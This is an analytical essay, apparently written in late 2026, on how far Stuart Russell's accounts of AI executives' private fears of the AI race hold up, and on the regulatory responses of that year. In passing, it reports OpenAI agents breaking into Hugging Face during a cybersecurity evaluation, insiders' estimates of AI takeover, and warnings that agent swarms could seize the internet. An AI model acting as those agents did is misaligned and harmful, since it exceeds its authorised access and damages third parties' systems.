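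Russell often uses Boeing's 737 Max to answer the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Two crashes killed 346 people, and he argues that the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation because of lax oversight. But US regulators had certified the 737 Max. The case shows that a license does little to ensure safety when the regulator relies too heavily on the company it is supposed to check, which supports Decorte's worry about expertise.

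Russell's red lines also don't guarantee that a system meets his risk threshold. He said in January 2026 that regulation is effective only if complying with it necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level. His red lines fail that test because, as his Senate statement says, a system could satisfy them and still cause harm. He defends them as a first step that would force companies to make their systems more predictable. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a risk is as low as one in 100 million, and Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests that forecasters can't supply the proof. They calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who systematically overestimates rare events. Until someone finds a way to prove it, enforcing the threshold would amount to a ban on AGI.

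Russell accepts this consequence. In September 2026 he responded in the Guardian to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, which Amodei had compared to sending out a safety car during a Formula 1 race. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Internetua, Russell wrote that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, and that if this takes more than a year, so be it. He compared Amodei's approach to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to have finished the tests. He agreed with Amodei that models above a given level of capability should have safety certificates. A former safety lead at OpenAI has also made the nuclear comparison, and called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releases, according to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like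 nuclear power plants*.

### Whether regulation has to wait for a disaster

The executive in Russell's best-known story thinks that governments will not regulate AI before a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The response to Chernobyl only partly supports this prediction. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and the other on emergency assistance. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each member to have a licensing system and a regulator, but members enforce it mainly by reviewing each other's reports.

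Governments already regulated nuclear power before Chernobyl. The United States had required licenses for commercial reactors since 1954, before it had any. Chernobyl led governments to extend and tighten their rules, whereas the executive expects a disaster to make them start regulating AI.

Among the other industries on Russell's list, US drug regulation fits the prediction well. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Russell wants essentially the same rule for AI, and the disaster that led to the drug law was far smaller than Chernobyl. Aviation does not fit well. Congress introduced federal aircraft certification in 1926, partly because the industry thought passengers would not trust unregulated planes and asked for it, so company leaders who want regulation can sometimes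 get it without a catastrophe.

In 2026 the US government took some forceful steps before any disaster on that scale. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An executive order that month also set out a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result of both steps as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

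Then in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The official response has come mostly from investigators and courts. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026). No federal law requiring proof of safety followed. In September, Internetua reported, President Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as fake and said that legal limits on AI would help China.

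These measures are serious uses of government power, but not what Russell means by serious regulation. The export-control order shows that Washington can take a frontier model offline, so the executive was too pessimistic if he meant that governments would do nothing. But a company can decline to join a voluntary framework, and the 19-day order doesn't set out what developers must prove before the next release. The lawsuit could make carelessness expensive, though only after the harm has occurred. If the executive meant binding rules that would end the race, his prediction still held in early December 2026. The break-in was much too small to test the other half of his prediction, that a real disaster would change governments' minds.

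## How far the accounts can be relied on, and how others have responded

The evidence for the Chernobyl remark is Russell's memory of what one unnamed executive told him. Nobody else has claimed to have heard the remark. No recording or note of the conversation has surfaced, nor has any public confirmation or denial from a company or executive.

That silence means little, because the executive would identify himself by confirming the story, and denials from other executives would help reporters narrow the list. Hassabis, whom Russell named, doesn't appear to have disputed the testimony about him, but he would have little reason to deny worrying about the AI race.

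### Russell as a witness

Russell could have misremembered the Chernobyl remark, made it more striking in the retelling, or invented it. Invention is the least likely, because the executive knows what he said and Russell would presumably lose his access to company leaders if they thought he made things up. When Russell named an executive under oath, his claim was much milder than the stories he tells on podcasts. This suggests that he is careful when someone can contradict him, but he may be less careful otherwise.

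Russell's versions of the story agree on its core, so he isn't improvising. But they all come from him, so they don't independently confirm one another. If he misunderstood the executive in the original conversation, every version repeats the mistake.

The most likely fault in Russell's account is that it makes the executive's remarks sound stronger than they were. Russell campaigns for regulation, and the story strongly supports his case because an industry insider says in it that only governments can end the race. His paraphrases of public remarks also tend to be stronger than the originals. The executive probably did say something close to "best case", but he may have been less certain than Russell's retelling suggests.

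Even a perfect transcript of these private conversations might not show what the executives really think. They know who Russell is when they talk to him, and people often tell a critic the part of their view that he will agree with. The same chief executive may sound quite confident in front of investors the next day.

### The trial in May 2026

Musk's lawsuit gave Russell a chance to describe the dangers of AI to a jury, but on 30 April 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted a request from OpenAI's lawyers to bar him from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo protested that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

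Her reason was the scope of the case. Musk claimed that OpenAI's founders had violated a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business, and the jury could decide that without settling whether AI might kill everyone. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also said, "There are risks, sure." Her remark to Molo that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible" suggests some skepticism, and she may have sorted the risks in his report partly by how well he had supported them. But she made no finding that extinction is unlikely, and she didn't rule on whether Russell reports his conversations accurately.

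Russell took the stand on 4 May. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, the AI risks he listed were racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead users to psychosis. He also came quite close to the forbidden subject when he told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Neither SecurityWeek nor eWeek reports him repeating anything an executive had told him privately.

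According to eWeek, OpenAI's cross-examination narrowed the legal relevance of Russell's testimony. He could describe a dangerous race but not show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

Musk's side paid Russell well, though reports differ on how much. SecurityWeek gives his rate as $5,000 an hour. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours ($160,000) and $1,500 an hour after that. The money doesn't explain Russell's opinions well, because he had published them for years before Musk hired him, but it is a reason for some caution about what he emphasizes. His remark about Hassabis came in pre-trial testimony for the same side, and a story about a race that nobody can leave was useful to Musk's lawyers.

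### Other reports of private fears

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gave a similar account in September 2023, more than two years before Russell's testimony. He said that many corporate leaders he had talked to privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race with one another. But Tegmark isn't a very independent witness, because Russell advises his institute, both men had signed its call for a pause in March 2023, and executives would have had the same reasons to sound sympathetic to either of them.

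Tegmark didn't name the leaders he meant, but Amodei probably wasn't one of them. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the idea of pausing "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Jacob Coxon is a better independent source. He worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. They were speaking to a colleague rather than a visiting critic, so they had less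 reason to tell him what he wanted to hear.

Coxon also gave up money to speak out. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he pointed out that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His account supports Russell's general claim that leaders are more frightened than they sound, but not the Chernobyl story in particular, since he doesn't mention governments waiting for a disaster. Because he groups executives with senior researchers, it is unclear how many chief executives he has heard.

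There is much more evidence about staff, and much of it comes from named people. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend. In reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI could not give a probability for literal extinction but described the pace of development as "frankly terrifying". The people who replied to Coxon were probably more worried than their average colleague.

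Still, these replies support much of what Russell says about company staff. He reported that they admit they have no solution to the control problem, and Hubinger has now said nearly the same in public. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's claim that staff admit they are not really working on a solution.

The open letter with 1,367 signatures that Russell wrote about appears to be *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers wanted a way to slow development if that ever became necessary, but a person could sign without thinking that it should be used yet or that extinction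 is likely.

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the request, Fortune (2026) reported, so it was also not a protest by staff against their bosses. Yet 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They apparently saw some risk in putting their names to even this mild request.

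Some insiders later went further. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes a New York City Council hearing that October where Coxon said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The companies could not tell the council how big the risk was.

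Turner also described trying to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon that he said placed no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed before the executives had finished evaluating the proposals. The episode shows that a leader's willingness to listen to a worried person may do little to change what the company does, which matters here because Russell's evidence consists largely of such conversations. It has no bearing on whether Hassabis fears extinction.

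### What the leaders said openly in 2026

During 2026, company leaders began to say publicly much of what Russell had attributed to them. In June, Anthropic declined to call for a pause by a single company. According to Quartz (2026), it said a credible slowdown would require several leading labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. This is close to the position Russell attributes to Amodei and Hassabis.

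In September, the leading labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development after Amodei published an essay. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers.

On 30 November several leaders gave more detail. Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) present this proposal alongside a statement from Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, endorsing the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

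Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

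These statements support Russell's account of the race between companies. He said that leaders felt unable to slow down alone and wanted someone to impose limits on all of them, and by November several had said the same under their own names. He reported this months before most of them said it, which counts in his favor.

Later public statements fit less well with Russell's belief, stated in February, that each chief executive "wants to disarm". In November Amodei still rejected a halt, and Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei also wrote in September that he had become convinced of the need for a slower pace "over the last few months", citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Neither development would have weighed much on him in February. Amodei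 could have wished for a general halt before he decided to campaign for a slowdown, but Russell may also have heard "we would slow down if everyone did" and repeated it as a wish to stop.

No leader has publicly called a disaster the best case. The nearest parallel is Amodei's warning in September that, within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That cost is at about the low end of what Russell counts as a Chernobyl-scale disaster. But Amodei presented it as something a slowdown could prevent, and he has kept asking governments to act. If he is the executive Russell described, he has either become more hopeful or is keeping his pessimism private.

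The gap between leaders' private and public views has narrowed a great deal on the race, but rather less on stopping. Russell's account is still the only evidence that any leader has given up hope of governments acting in time.

### Whether the fear is marketing

Critics attribute the companies' public warnings to self-interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that businesses with many small custom models could not. In October 2025, he had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to win favorable regulation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's September essay made the case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power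 with Anthropic". PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts and former government evaluators also said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

The usual reply is that more of the industry would frighten people if it were good for business. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most other AI companies depend on, has called the worries "made up". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that he has also accused the chief executives who issue apocalyptic warnings of having "a god complex". Pichai has warned about missing out on AI's benefits.

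This reply works against the idea that warnings of doom are a sales pitch for AI in general, but it is weaker against Sacks's argument. Nvidia earns more when more companies build AI, so Huang has no reason to want rules that keep newcomers out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic might gain from them. Their leaders can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the regulation that costs their rivals most, so their proposals deserve scrutiny on that ground.

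The objection is also much weaker against private accounts than against public essays. An executive who stays anonymous gets no publicity for his company. He might hope that Russell will pass on a sympathetic picture of reluctant leaders, but telling a campaigner for strict regulation that he is trapped in a deadly race is unlikely to protect his company's market. As for staff, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving. That is easy to say, but Coxon did give up his equity.

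### Whether the leaders' fears are evidence about AI

The leaders may be sincere and still be wrong. Russell's accounts would give outsiders evidence about the technology if the leaders had become afraid because of what they saw inside their companies, but several were afraid long before there was much to see. Altman wrote a blog post about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI was founded. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, and Musk says he helped found OpenAI because he was worried about Google. Fear was part of the reason these men entered the field, so it can't simply be a reaction to secret results.

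Their opinions are also not independent. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that one of the prominent researchers who backed Coxon's warning when Coxon resigned was Paul Christiano, who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Ten worried people who have read and argued with each other for a decade are weaker evidence than ten who formed their opinions separately.

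Insiders see unreleased models before anyone else, so it matters when they change their minds. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A shift like that is better evidence than a fear someone has held since 2015, because something new presumably caused it. Outsiders would learn more from the test results behind the shift than from another account of how worried the staff are. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he explained his own change of mind, and people can study that incident without trusting him or Russell.
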